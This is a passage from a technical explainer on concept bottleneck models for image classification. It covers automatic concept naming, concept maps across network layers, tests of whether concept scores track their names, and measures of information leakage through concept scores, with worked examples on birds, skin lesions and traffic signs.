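5. A sparse linear head learns the classes from the concept scores, with a limit on how many concepts contribute to a decision.

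Discover-then-Name passes on the SAE features themselves, but De Santis and colleagues treat a feature's name as a hypothesis and therefore train a new layer on labels. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature but labels the images according to that name, the new layer will learn the concept the name describes. The model then loses whatever the original feature contributed, but its concept scores still match their names.

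The limit in step 5 uses the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, the contribution of a concept is the size of its score times its weight. NCC is the number of concepts, taken from the largest contribution down, needed to reach 95% of the total, averaged over images and classes. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the five largest contributions were 4.64 (for "black mask across eyes"), 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, and the others were negligible. The first three make up 94% of the total of 8.52 and the first four make up 97%, so the count is four.

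*Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (MIT News) describes the limit as five concepts per prediction, but five is an average, and other concepts can share the last 5%. Across all 200 bird species, the head still uses 271 of its 278 concepts.

| Accuracy at an NCC of 5 | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
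| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept searched for in every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-Free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The new method beat its rivals on all three datasets but stayed 3 to 7 points below the original networks. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the gap was about 2.5 points on birds and ImageNet and 4 points on skin lesions. There is no ImageNet result for VLG-CBM, which would have taken about 300 days to produce on one graphics card.

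Discover-then-Name is probably better than its scores suggest, because it has to use CLIP, while the others used networks trained on each task, and because the strict limit lowers its scores considerably. In a comparison by Gong and colleagues without this limit, it scored within 2.5 points of a plain linear classifier on CLIP features, averaged over three datasets.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. The method depends heavily on the language model that does this work. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 lowered accuracy at the same limit by only 2 points on birds, but from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, partly because the open model gave many features the same vague names.

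### Maps of concepts across layers

Replacing one layer leaves the earlier layers unexplained. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) describes several layers of an unmodified network and the links between them.

One method starts at the deepest layer being studied and groups the locations in each image by the similarity of their activations. It then divides each group using the activations of the preceding layer, continuing layer by layer towards the input, to produce a set of image regions for each layer. Each region goes through the network again with the rest of the image blanked out, so that its surroundings can't affect the result. Regions with similar activations form a cluster, and each cluster is a concept that a person can inspect as a set of image pieces.

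To weight a link, they find the direction $V$ of the earlier concept in the same way as a post-hoc CBM does. They then calculate

$$S = \nabla \big\lVert f_l(f_j(x)) - q_l \big\rVert_2 \cdot V,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation at the earlier layer, $f_l$ computes the later layer from it, and $q_l$ is the centre of the later concept's cluster. $S$ shows how the distance to that centre changes after a small step along $V$. If the distance shrinks, the earlier concept contributes to the later one.

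In a map for the class "tow truck", wheels and patches of asphalt combine into "wheel on the road". In the last layer, one concept covers the truck and another covers a background of road, trees, people and the car being towed. Both strongly influence the output, which would alert an engineer that the network relies partly on the scene.

Kowal and colleagues test the concepts by suppressing one at random in each of four layers and observing the effect on the network. They test the links by checking whether strong paths through the map coincide with high scores for the class. The first test is better evidence of what the network uses because it changes the network, while the second only looks for a correlation.

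*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) proposes the Interlayer Concept Graph, which can follow a single image, whereas the Connectome summarises a whole class. The graph's basic unit is the activation vector at one location, paired with a map of the input pixels that produced it. In a convolutional network, the method builds this map backwards through the layers. If location $i$ contributes $\hat{v}_{i}$ to a later vector $v$, its share is $\langle \hat{v}_{i}, v\rangle / \lVert v\rVert^2$. For example, contributions of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ to the vector $(3, 4)$ have shares of 9/25 and 16/25.

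These pixel maps are especially useful for vision transformers, whose attention layers mix information from distant patches. A feature may activate at a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the picture, so highlighting the active patch would suggest the wrong concept. Kim and colleagues sample 50,000 vectors per layer, favouring those that affect the output, and extract concepts from them using clustering or an SAE.

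They weight the links with integrated gradients, which add up a later concept's sensitivity to an earlier one as the earlier one grows from a baseline to its actual value. They chose this formula over others using an insertion and deletion test, which adds or removes the earlier concepts in order of their supposed importance. The better the formula, the more quickly the later concept appears or vanishes. However, removing concepts can create activations that the network never produces on real images, and its response to those may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

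### Reading the visual tokens of a multimodal model

Many multimodal language models already contain a boundary between a vision module and a language module. An image encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image, and a small network called the connector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same length as the vectors that represent words. The language model then processes the visual tokens and word vectors together. A 336 × 336-pixel image cut into 14 × 14-pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens.

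Since the visual tokens share a space with words, a simple way to read one is to list the words with the most similar vectors. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that the tokens in LLaVA, an open multimodal model, match words for the image content more closely in the later layers of the language model than in the early ones. A token may therefore be hard to read at the connector even though the language model can use it. When they removed the tokens at an object's location, the model became much worse at identifying the object. This shows that the information is concentrated there, though a list of nearby words may capture only part of it.

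### When the name does not fit the feature

Automatic names sound plausible even when they are wrong. For one correctly classified photograph of a Tibetan terrier, PCBM-ReD's leading concept was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". Another concept for the same photograph was "an animal with a black-tipped tail", which was also the leading concept for a cockerel. The 39 volunteers who rated the method's explanations preferred them to those of simpler versions. But people rating explanations don't see what a feature responds to in other images, so they can only rate whether a phrase suits the picture.

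The way a feature is displayed can also mislead the language model. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole led GPT-4.1 to name some of the skin-lesion model's features after skin tone. GPT-4.1's image labels are unreliable too. They agreed with CUB's human labels for 69.5% of images when it labelled images in grids and 74.0% when it saw one at a time, though noise in the human labels accounts for some of the disagreement. The trained concept layer for birds predicted GPT-4.1's own labels with an AUC of 0.90, which shows that the concepts are learnable but not that they are correct.

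In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) train a concept layer on a frozen classifier, along with a translator that turns concept activations into the input of an image generator. A person can raise one activation and watch the picture change, which is a better way to inspect a feature than looking at the photographs that activate it most. Those photographs might all share a yellow head, a black wing and a green background, but if raising the activation only turns the bird's head yellow, "yellow head" is a good name for the feature. The pictures can still mislead if the generator has learned that yellow heads and black wings go together and changes both.

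### When unnamed activation carries the decision

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs activations perfectly. If the interface only describes the activations, the part the SAE misses still reaches the later layers and can affect the output. If the interface replaces them, the designer can drop that part, as PCBM-ReD does with $\epsilon$, but a trained head may still recover unnamed information from the concept scores.

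Schmalwasser and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose the activations vary in only $m$ directions, so that $a = Uz$ for some vector $z$ with $m$ entries. A layer of $K$ random concepts computes $c = PUz$. If $K$ is at least $m$, a head can calculate

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger} c,$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, and then apply the original classifier. The concepts mean nothing, yet the predictions are identical. Srivastava and colleagues had proved that as many random concepts as activations are enough. This argument lowers the number to $m$, which may be far smaller.

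Limiting the concepts per decision makes such recovery harder. De Santis and colleagues compared their bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The real concepts did better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but not at about 10. Even under the stricter limit, the random phrases scored far above chance.

The contributions outside the 95% can also determine the prediction in close cases. Suppose the contributions to one species add up to 8.5 and those to a similar species to 8.3. The unlisted 5% of the first total is about 0.4, twice the difference between the two totals, so the listed concepts may explain why the bird is one of these two species but not which one. A designer can check this by setting the unlisted contributions to zero and seeing whether the prediction changes. She can also remove a listed concept. In one skin-lesion image that the model had wrongly classified as basal cell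 carcinoma, removing "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" corrected the diagnosis.

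## Checking that each concept score tracks its named concept

Removing a concept shows whether the head uses its score, but not whether the score tracks what the name describes. A reviewer can check the tracking with easier tests that need only labels, then move on to tests that need new images.

### Accuracy for one concept at a time

Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images show a bird with a crest. A detector that always outputs "absent" is right on the other 950 images. A second detector finds 40 of the 50 crests but also detects crests in 60 images that have none.

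| | Always "absent" | Finds 40 of 50 crests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it. It ranks the two detectors correctly, whereas plain accuracy ranks the useless one higher. ROC-AUC, called AUC so far, also identifies the useless detector, which gives every image the same score and so has an AUC of 0.5. But AUC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so it can be high even when most of the reported crests are wrong. A reviewer therefore needs precision as well.

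Averaging accuracy over concepts hides even more, because in a model with 112 concepts, one can fall from 100% to 50% and lower the mean by less than half a percentage point. Koh and colleagues plotted the accuracy of individual concepts and concluded that their models predicted each one well. For birds, though, they compared the results with random guessing, which is easier to beat than always answering "absent" when an attribute is rare. For the graded X-ray concepts, they also reported correlations between predicted and true values, which averaged at least 0.87.

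The test labels should be independent of whatever produced the training labels. If a VLM labelled both sets, a high test score shows only that the encoder has learned to imitate the VLM. The test labels should also describe individual images, not whole classes.

### Calibration

If people read a score as a probability, then the concept should be present in about 90% of the images that score 0.9. A common summary groups the images into bins by score and computes the expected calibration error,

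$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{c}_b - \bar{s}_b\big|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ images, $\bar{c}_b$ is the share of them that show the concept, and $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images score about 0.9, but only 120 of them show the concept. The other 800 score about 0.1, and 80 of them show it. Scores in the first bin are too high by 0.3 and those in the second are correct, so the ECE is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. Because the ECE can be this low when 40% of the images scoring about 0.9 don't show the concept, it is better to look at the individual bins.

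A simple repair is Platt scaling, which fits a new probability $\sigma(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(s) + b)$ to held-out labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) use it for the label probabilities of CBMs, and it works the same way for concept scores. If $a$ is positive, the images keep their order, so the AUC stays the same.

Good calibration doesn't make a detector useful. If 5% of images show a crest, a detector that gives every image a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated.

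### Top-scoring images

A reviewer can also look at the images with the highest scores for a concept. This quickly reveals some wrong names, such as "boat" for a concept whose highest-scoring images all show empty water. However, the ten highest-scoring crest images don't show how the other 40 crests scored, so she should also check images from the middle of the range and high-scoring images that annotators marked as lacking the concept.

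The highest-scoring images usually share several properties, so it may be unclear which one the score tracks. Some methods instead change the pixels of an arbitrary image to maximise the score. Parekh and colleagues found the resulting images hard to interpret. For a concept that responded to yellow heads, the method produced repeated patterns in which a person would struggle to recognise a yellow head.

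### Evidence from the right part of the image

Koh and colleagues' bird models predicted concepts accurately, but early tests suggested that the predictions relied on the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* examined them with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects a score. Its main method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$ and adds up the sensitivity of the concept score $g_j$ to pixel $i$ along the way:

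$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The saliency maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". This happened in both jointly and independently trained models, on training images where both models had predicted the concept correctly.

The paper also compared which concepts mattered for predicting the species in a trained CBM with which mattered in a head given true concept values. The agreement ($R^2$) was 0.47 for the sequential model and only 0.24 for the joint one.

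Saliency maps are themselves unreliable evidence, and the paper concedes that existing methods may not suit CBMs. It is more direct to change the image and see what happens to the score. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this in several ways. One was a worst-case test, which leaves the concept's own region $L_j$ untouched and searches for the change elsewhere that moves the score most:

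$$\max_{x' \,:\, x'_a = x_a \text{ for all } a \in L_j} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

They average the result over concepts and call it "locality leakage", although it measures sensitivity to pixels and not leakage as defined here.

They ran this test on artificial pictures in which each position holds a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the right-hand shape doesn't help the encoder identify the left-hand one. Every trained model predicted all concepts and labels correctly, but changes outside a concept's own region still moved its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images did not bring this change below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

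These numbers come from a worst-case search, which can find pictures that would never occur in practice. Raman and colleagues therefore also compared scores for ordinary pictures that agree on one concept and differ on others. On scenes with eight shapes, the largest difference averaged only 0.06 once training included half of the concept combinations. So the scores can depend on the wrong region in the worst case but depend on it only slightly in ordinary pictures.

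For photographs, they blacked out one body part at a time on CUB and one object at a time on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. The table shows how far the concept scores moved on average.

| | CUB, named part covered | CUB, another part covered | COCO, named object covered | COCO, another object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-Free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
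| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A good encoder's prediction for a concept would change a lot when the named part is covered and little when other parts are. On bird images, the two changes are almost equal for every model. In one example, covering the tail left the prediction of its colour unchanged, presumably because the encoder inferred the colour from the head and body. Using larger masks did not widen the gap much, and neither did filling the mask with an average colour instead of black.

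Raman and colleagues recommend embedding and probabilistic models as partial remedies. The table supports this only weakly, because a detector that ignored the image would have zeros in every column, and on birds these models mainly respond less to everything. The strongest evidence for the recommendation is the probabilistic model's result on COCO, where it responded three times as strongly to losing the object the concept names as to losing another.

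*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) attributes this problem largely to the data. It found that CBMs can use the right input features, on synthetic and real images, when the concept labels are accurate and the concepts do not always occur together. CUB meets neither condition, because its class-level labels don't account for hidden body parts and give every bird of a species the same attributes. The worst-case results on independent shapes don't contradict this explanation, since they concern pixel changes designed to fool the network.

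### Changing only the named concept

Editing an image replaces the evidence for a concept with evidence for a different answer, instead of only removing it as a mask does. If someone changes a cardinal's wings from red to yellow, the "yellow wing" score should rise, the "red wing" score should fall, and the scores for the beak and tail should stay the same. An encoder that recognises the cardinal and infers its usual attributes from the species will still give "red wing" a high score.

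*SUB* (2025) supplies bird pictures for this test. It takes species from CUB and uses an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, to draw each with one attribute that the species does not normally have. It has 50 pictures for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute, or 38,400 in total. Colours were the easiest attributes to change. To change shapes and patterns, the generator needed a second species as a guide, such as one that already has the desired beak.

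A guide species could bring some of its other features into the picture, and then a change in score would not be due to the named attribute alone. Scores may also shift because the pictures are generated rather than photographed. A reviewer can check for this second effect by generating the same species without the substitution.

There is a related problem with Parekh and colleagues' generator, which redraws an image as one concept's activation rises. Its training rewards images that the classifier puts in the same class as the original, so the generator may add details typical of that class.

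### Separating concepts that occur together

The correlations that cause an encoder's mistakes also make them hard to detect. For example, the score for "white tail" might track the colour of the chest instead of the tail.

| | White tail | Other tail |
|---|---|---|
| White chest | 480 images | 20 images |
| Other chest | 20 images | 480 images |

The score is right on 960 of these 1,000 images, and both its balanced accuracy and its AUC are 0.96. But it is wrong on all 40 images where chest and tail differ. If the reviewer computes accuracy for each cell of the table and averages the results, the average is 50%.

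Training on images with unusual concept combinations is also the best way to make each score track its own concept. Raman and colleagues trained models on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in a dataset. Training on more combinations made each score depend less on the other concepts in the artificial scenes, CUB and COCO. A designer with a limited labelling budget should therefore look for images with unusual combinations, such as white-chested birds with dark tails, before collecting more images of common ones.

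This test works only for concepts that somebody thought to separate. If birds with white tails usually appear against water, and "water" isn't in the concept set, the table above won't show that the white-tail score follows the background.

### A benchmark with known answers

With real concept datasets, it is hard to tell whether poor results come from the model or the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and found at least one problem in each of the ten most popular datasets, such as noisy, missing or subjective concept labels. CUB, which has all three problems, appears in 72 of the papers. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built two generators that produce images from known concept values.

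The first draws cartoon robots of two types, called Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts with two basic forms, and the feet and hands also come in subtypes, which gives 7,680 different robots. The probability that a robot is a Glorp is

$$\sigma\big(4.2\,(6n + 8p - 3k - 2e - 16.5)\big),$$

where $n$ counts how many of five features it has (closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears), and $p$, $k$ and $e$ are 1 if it has pointy feet, knees and elbows. A robot with three of the five features, flat feet and no knees or elbows gets $18 - 16.5 = 1.5$ inside the brackets and is a Glorp with a probability of 99.8%. If it also has knees, the sum becomes −1.5 and it is almost certainly a Drent.

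The researcher therefore knows every concept value, how much each concept matters and which concepts the model lacks. The models see only 32-pixel images with concept labels. The "oracle" concept set has seven concepts from the true rule. The "discovered" set imitates an annotator who has seen only six of the ten foot shapes and who names each of them instead of distinguishing pointy feet from flat ones. Two other sets use concepts written by a language model or chosen by CLIP, and another uses the discovered concepts with labels from CLIP.

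| Task accuracy, as trained → with true concept values | Oracle concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% |

After correction, every model with the right concepts beat an end-to-end network, which reached 88%, but no model with the discovered concepts did. Forty per cent of the test robots have a kind of foot that was absent from training, so all six foot concepts are false for them and correcting the concepts can't show whether their feet are pointy. The concept embedding model's vectors contained this information, since a separate classifier trained on such robots could read it with 99% accuracy, but the head could make little use of it.

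The encoder detected knees no better than chance, because they are almost invisible at 32 pixels. Its mean accuracy would still have been 93% if it had been perfect on the other six oracle concepts. A simulated expert and a language model, used as correctors, each gave the right value about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain in accuracy, but the language model's achieved only 11% because its mistakes were concentrated on knees.

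For the automatically chosen or labelled concepts, replacing the scores with true values mostly made the models worse. Accuracy also fell when the experimenters "corrected" scores to the values the model had already predicted, so these models had been relying on leakage.

The second generator draws completed Sudoku boards, and the model judges whether each board is valid. Its 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. At high resolution, the ordinary CBM got 97.5% of the concepts right, but it got at least one wrong on 25% of the boards. At low resolution, concept accuracy fell to 92.3%, and 59% of the boards had an error. If the errors had been independent, about 50% and 89% of the boards would have had one. The actual shares were lower because one misread digit can cause errors in the row, column and block concepts at once.

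Skirzyński and colleagues also measured what share of the boards a model could classify while staying 99% accurate, leaving the rest to a person. The ordinary CBM could classify 80% of them at high resolution and 59% at low resolution. The end-to-end network could classify less than 5% at either resolution, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once.

Skirzyński and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers may not carry over to photographs. The causes of failure are more likely to carry over, because a missing or undetectable concept creates the same difficulty in a medical image as in a cartoon. The robot generator would also suit the edit test, since a designer could draw the same robot with and without knees.

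### Replacing names with nonsense

Another check is to rebuild the model with meaningless concepts and compare its task accuracy with the original's. The meaningless concepts have to be in place before the concept layer is trained. Renaming the concepts of a finished model cannot change its output, because the head doesn't take the names as input.

One version uses random directions in place of concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared post-hoc CBMs that used real concepts with ones that used the same number of random directions. As that number grew, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and the learned concepts did only marginally better than the random directions. The real concepts came from human labels, a public database and a language model.

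Another version gives nonsense names to the automatic labeller. For their "bird pizza" test, De Santis and colleagues put "bird" in front of short words drawn at random from a dictionary, so that the labeller would find some of the phrases in the images. VLG-CBM's detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for its class, and each nonsense phrase took the place of an original concept on one class's list. Any box the detector drew for "bird pizza" therefore identified the species, and the model could classify some photographs correctly from one or two meaningless concepts.

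VLMs can also give high scores to nonsense. When Tapli and colleagues tested several VLMs on ImageNet100, one gave high scores to both sensible concepts and random strings. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an image shows a concept unless nonsense phrases score lower.

If accuracy stays the same when random concepts replace the named ones, task accuracy is not evidence that the scores track their names, though the original scores may still be correct. A model could detect wings and beaks perfectly and be no more accurate than one with random concepts, because both pass on enough information to identify the species. Distinguishing the two models requires comparing their scores with independent concept labels.

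### What each test can miss

On the German traffic signs, the word reader would pass most of these tests. It can have perfect accuracy and AUC and well-calibrated scores, and its top images can all show octagons. Masking the plate doesn't reveal the problem either, because it removes both the word and the shape. The word reader fails only on edited signs, such as a blank octagon.

| Test | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
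|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and recall per concept | Rare concepts that the encoder never reports; inverted scores | Use of any evidence that always accompanies the concept in the test data |
| AUC | Scores that don't separate images with and without the concept | Overconfidence; a badly chosen threshold |
| Calibration | Scores that overstate or understate the probability | A constant score equal to the concept's frequency |
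| Top-scoring images | Names that don't fit the best matches | Missed examples; properties that all the best matches share |
| Saliency maps and masks | Evidence from the wrong part of the image | The wrong property in the right place |
| Edits to one concept | Reliance on the class or on another property | Shortcuts that nobody thought to edit; side effects of the edit |
| Separated combinations | Reliance on another named concept | Reliance on something outside the concept set |
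| Synthetic benchmark | Missing concepts; weaknesses of an architecture | Problems that arise only in real photographs |
| Nonsense concepts | Task accuracy that doesn't depend on what the concepts mean | Which of the real concepts are wrong |

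## Measuring and controlling leakage

A concept score can be correct on every image and still give the head information about more than that concept. In the traffic sign example, all four signs are red, and "no entry" and "yield" have the same true values for "octagonal", "red" and "has digits", so a head that receives only true values can classify at most 75% of the signs correctly. Suppose the encoder outputs the true values for "octagonal" and "has digits", but scores "red" at 0.99 on yield signs and 0.90 on the other three. At a threshold of 0.5, every concept is still correct on every image.

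The head can keep its old formulas for the first three signs and compute the score for "yield" as

$$1 - \text{octagonal} - \text{digits} + 100\,(\text{red} - 0.945).$$

The last term is 4.5 on yield signs and −4.5 on the others, so the head now classifies every sign correctly. A person who checks the scores finds three correct concepts and a correct output, but can't tell from them that the head used the second decimal place of the "red" score to identify the yield sign.

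### Two kinds of leakage

Task leakage is extra information about the label. Concept $i$ has it if its score tells us more about the label than its true value does:

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y).$$

The true value of "red" never changes, so it carries no information about the class. The score separates one sign from the other three, so it carries

$$\tfrac14\log_2 4 + \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

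Inter-concept leakage occurs when the predicted score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does, $I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$. The "red" score has a little of this too. A score of 0.99 rules out an octagonal sign, which gives 0.12 bits about "octagonal", whereas the true value of "red" gives none.

The stricter measure $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ counts only what the scores add to all the true concept values together. Here it is 0.5 bits, which is exactly what the incomplete concept set lacked. The remaining 0.31 bits repeat information the head already gets from the other two concepts, namely that a yield sign is not octagonal and has no digits.

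### The first demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found leakage in a jointly trained model but not in a sequential one, which suggested that training the encoder without the task would prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it does not. They took a set of handwritten digits, half of them odd, and removed every 4 and 5. The encoder learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then trained a second network to predict from the two concept scores whether the digit was odd. The true concept values are the same for every image, so accuracy without leakage would have been 50%, but it was 69%.

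The concept probabilities leaked information even though the encoder had no incentive to help with the task, because a concept probability always depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Two digits can both be clearly not a 4 while one looks more like a 4 than the other. In this test, the two probabilities had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

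A second test removed a concept that the task needed. The label was 1 if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the jointly trained model had concept labels for only two of them. A head given only the true values of those two concepts cannot determine the label when they disagree, which limits its AUC to 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

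Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unnamed value, hoping that it would capture the missing concept and keep that information out of the named scores. This did not work reliably. The extra value predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 between runs, and it sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead.

Concept whitening also failed, although it makes the axes of a layer uncorrelated. Two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one fully determines the other. For example, if a value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, it has no correlation with its square.

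### Scores for leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the two kinds of leakage into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of a concept is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Dividing by the entropy of the label keeps the score between 0 and 1. For "red", the score is 0.81/2 = 0.41, since four equally common signs have an entropy of 2 bits. The other two concepts score 0, so the model's average is 0.14. In a model with 112 concepts, one concept that leaks this much would add less than 0.004 to the average, so a designer should check each concept separately.

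The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts. It first rescales the mutual information of any two quantities $a$ and $b$ by their entropies,

$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}},$$

and then subtracts the value for the true concepts from the value for the scores:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

The leakage measure is positive if two concepts' scores have more in common than the concepts themselves do. The overlap between concepts that really occur together, such as a yellow crown and a yellow breast, therefore doesn't count as leakage.

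The older oracle impurity score (OIS) uses small neural networks instead of mutual information. For every pair of concepts, a network predicts the true value of concept $j$ from the score of concept $i$, and its AUC is one entry in a table. The OIS measures how far this table is from the one produced when the networks are given true values instead of scores. In the traffic-sign example, the entry for predicting "octagonal" from "red" rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The niche impurity score (NIS) does something similar for groups of scores, so it can detect information about a concept that several other scores carry jointly, but like the OIS, it doesn't measure task leakage.

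Parisini and colleagues tested which scores are useful by comparing them with the accuracy a model loses when its head receives true concept values, relative to a head trained on true values from the start. On Shapes3D, for instance, two models both predicted every concept and label correctly. When their heads received true concept values, one model matched the reference head and the other fell 67 percentage points below it. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models, but the OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to do so.

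| Correlation with lost accuracy | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS in all eight comparisons. The paper claims the same for ICL, but the OIS did slightly better in three of the eight, all on artificial images. More seriously, the OIS was well above zero for hard, independently trained models, which can pass on only their bits. The NIS was very high for these models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

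The evidence on the OIS is mixed, however. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* compared several kinds of model on five datasets and found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90 between the OIS and how much information the models retained about attributes outside the concept set. The OIS may therefore be good enough to rank very different designs, but too noisy to compare similar ones or to show that a model has no leakage.

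A designer can also check for leakage with little effort and no concept labels by replacing every score with the model's own yes/no answer and seeing whether task accuracy changes. In the traffic-sign example, both 0.99 and 0.90 become 1, the head outputs "yield" for every sign, and accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. Skirzyński and colleagues also saw accuracy drop on two real datasets.

### When a low score means little

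A model that bypasses its concepts can have leakage scores near zero. For example, suppose the encoder outputs exactly 1 for "red" on every sign and also passes the head an unnamed value that is 1 for "yield". CTL and ICL are now zero for all three concepts, but the head uses the same hidden information as before. The scores therefore have to cover every input to the head, including any side channel.

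Concept embedding models have this problem even without an explicit side channel, because the person sees a probability for each concept while the head receives a vector. When Parisini and colleagues put more weight on learning the concepts, CTL and ICL measured on the probabilities fell, but the vectors held more information about other concepts. Someone who measured only the probabilities would conclude that leakage was disappearing. Leakage is harder to measure in the vectors. Estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so the values can't be compared directly with those for a yes/no concept.

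These models can also develop what the paper calls alignment leakage. During training, a simulated expert sometimes selects the "present" or "absent" vector according to the concept's true value. The encoder can learn to put more class information into the vector the expert will select. A correct intervention then improves the output partly because the selected vector contains this extra information. The effect appeared on CUB and one artificial dataset but not on three others. Where it occurs, improvement after a correction is not evidence that the head has learned to use the concept.

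Even for ordinary scores, CTL measures only the net difference. If a concept's true value carries 0.8 bits about the label, and a poor encoder preserves 0.3 of these but leaks 0.4 bits of other information about the label, the total of 0.7 is below 0.8 and CTL is zero. A low CTL is therefore evidence of low leakage only when the encoder predicts the concept well.

### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. Giving the concept loss too little weight caused the most obvious leakage. Increasing the weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and training often failed at weights above about 10. Logits leaked more than probabilities, even when the concept loss had a high weight. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

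A head that is too simple can also cause leakage. When the correct rule was not linear, models with a linear head leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the encoder distorted the concept scores to compensate for what the head could not compute. Designers who choose a linear head for readability can test for this problem before training an encoder by fitting both a linear and a more flexible head to the true concept values. If only the flexible head does well, an encoder trained with the linear head is likely to learn part of the rule, and that part will not be readable.

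### Hard values

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. Rounding turns both versions of the "red" score into 1, and a head trained on the rounded scores goes back to 75% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the class. A model with soft scores was still highly accurate, while one with hard scores was close to 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

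Leakage is still possible when concepts are passed as bits. An encoder trained jointly with the head could output 0 for "red" on yield signs to help the head identify them. But to give different outputs for two signs with the same true concepts, the encoder has to get at least one concept wrong, which lowers concept accuracy. The risk is greatest for concepts that are hard to detect, because a designer expects errors there and may not notice that they follow the class. Training the head on true concept values avoids rewarding the encoder for such errors.

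Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts can capture a lot about the images. This is not leakage as defined here, because each yes/no value may be correct.

### Penalising everything but the concept

Minimal CBMs, the remedy proposed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep soft representations but penalise any part that the concept's true value doesn't explain. Training maximises

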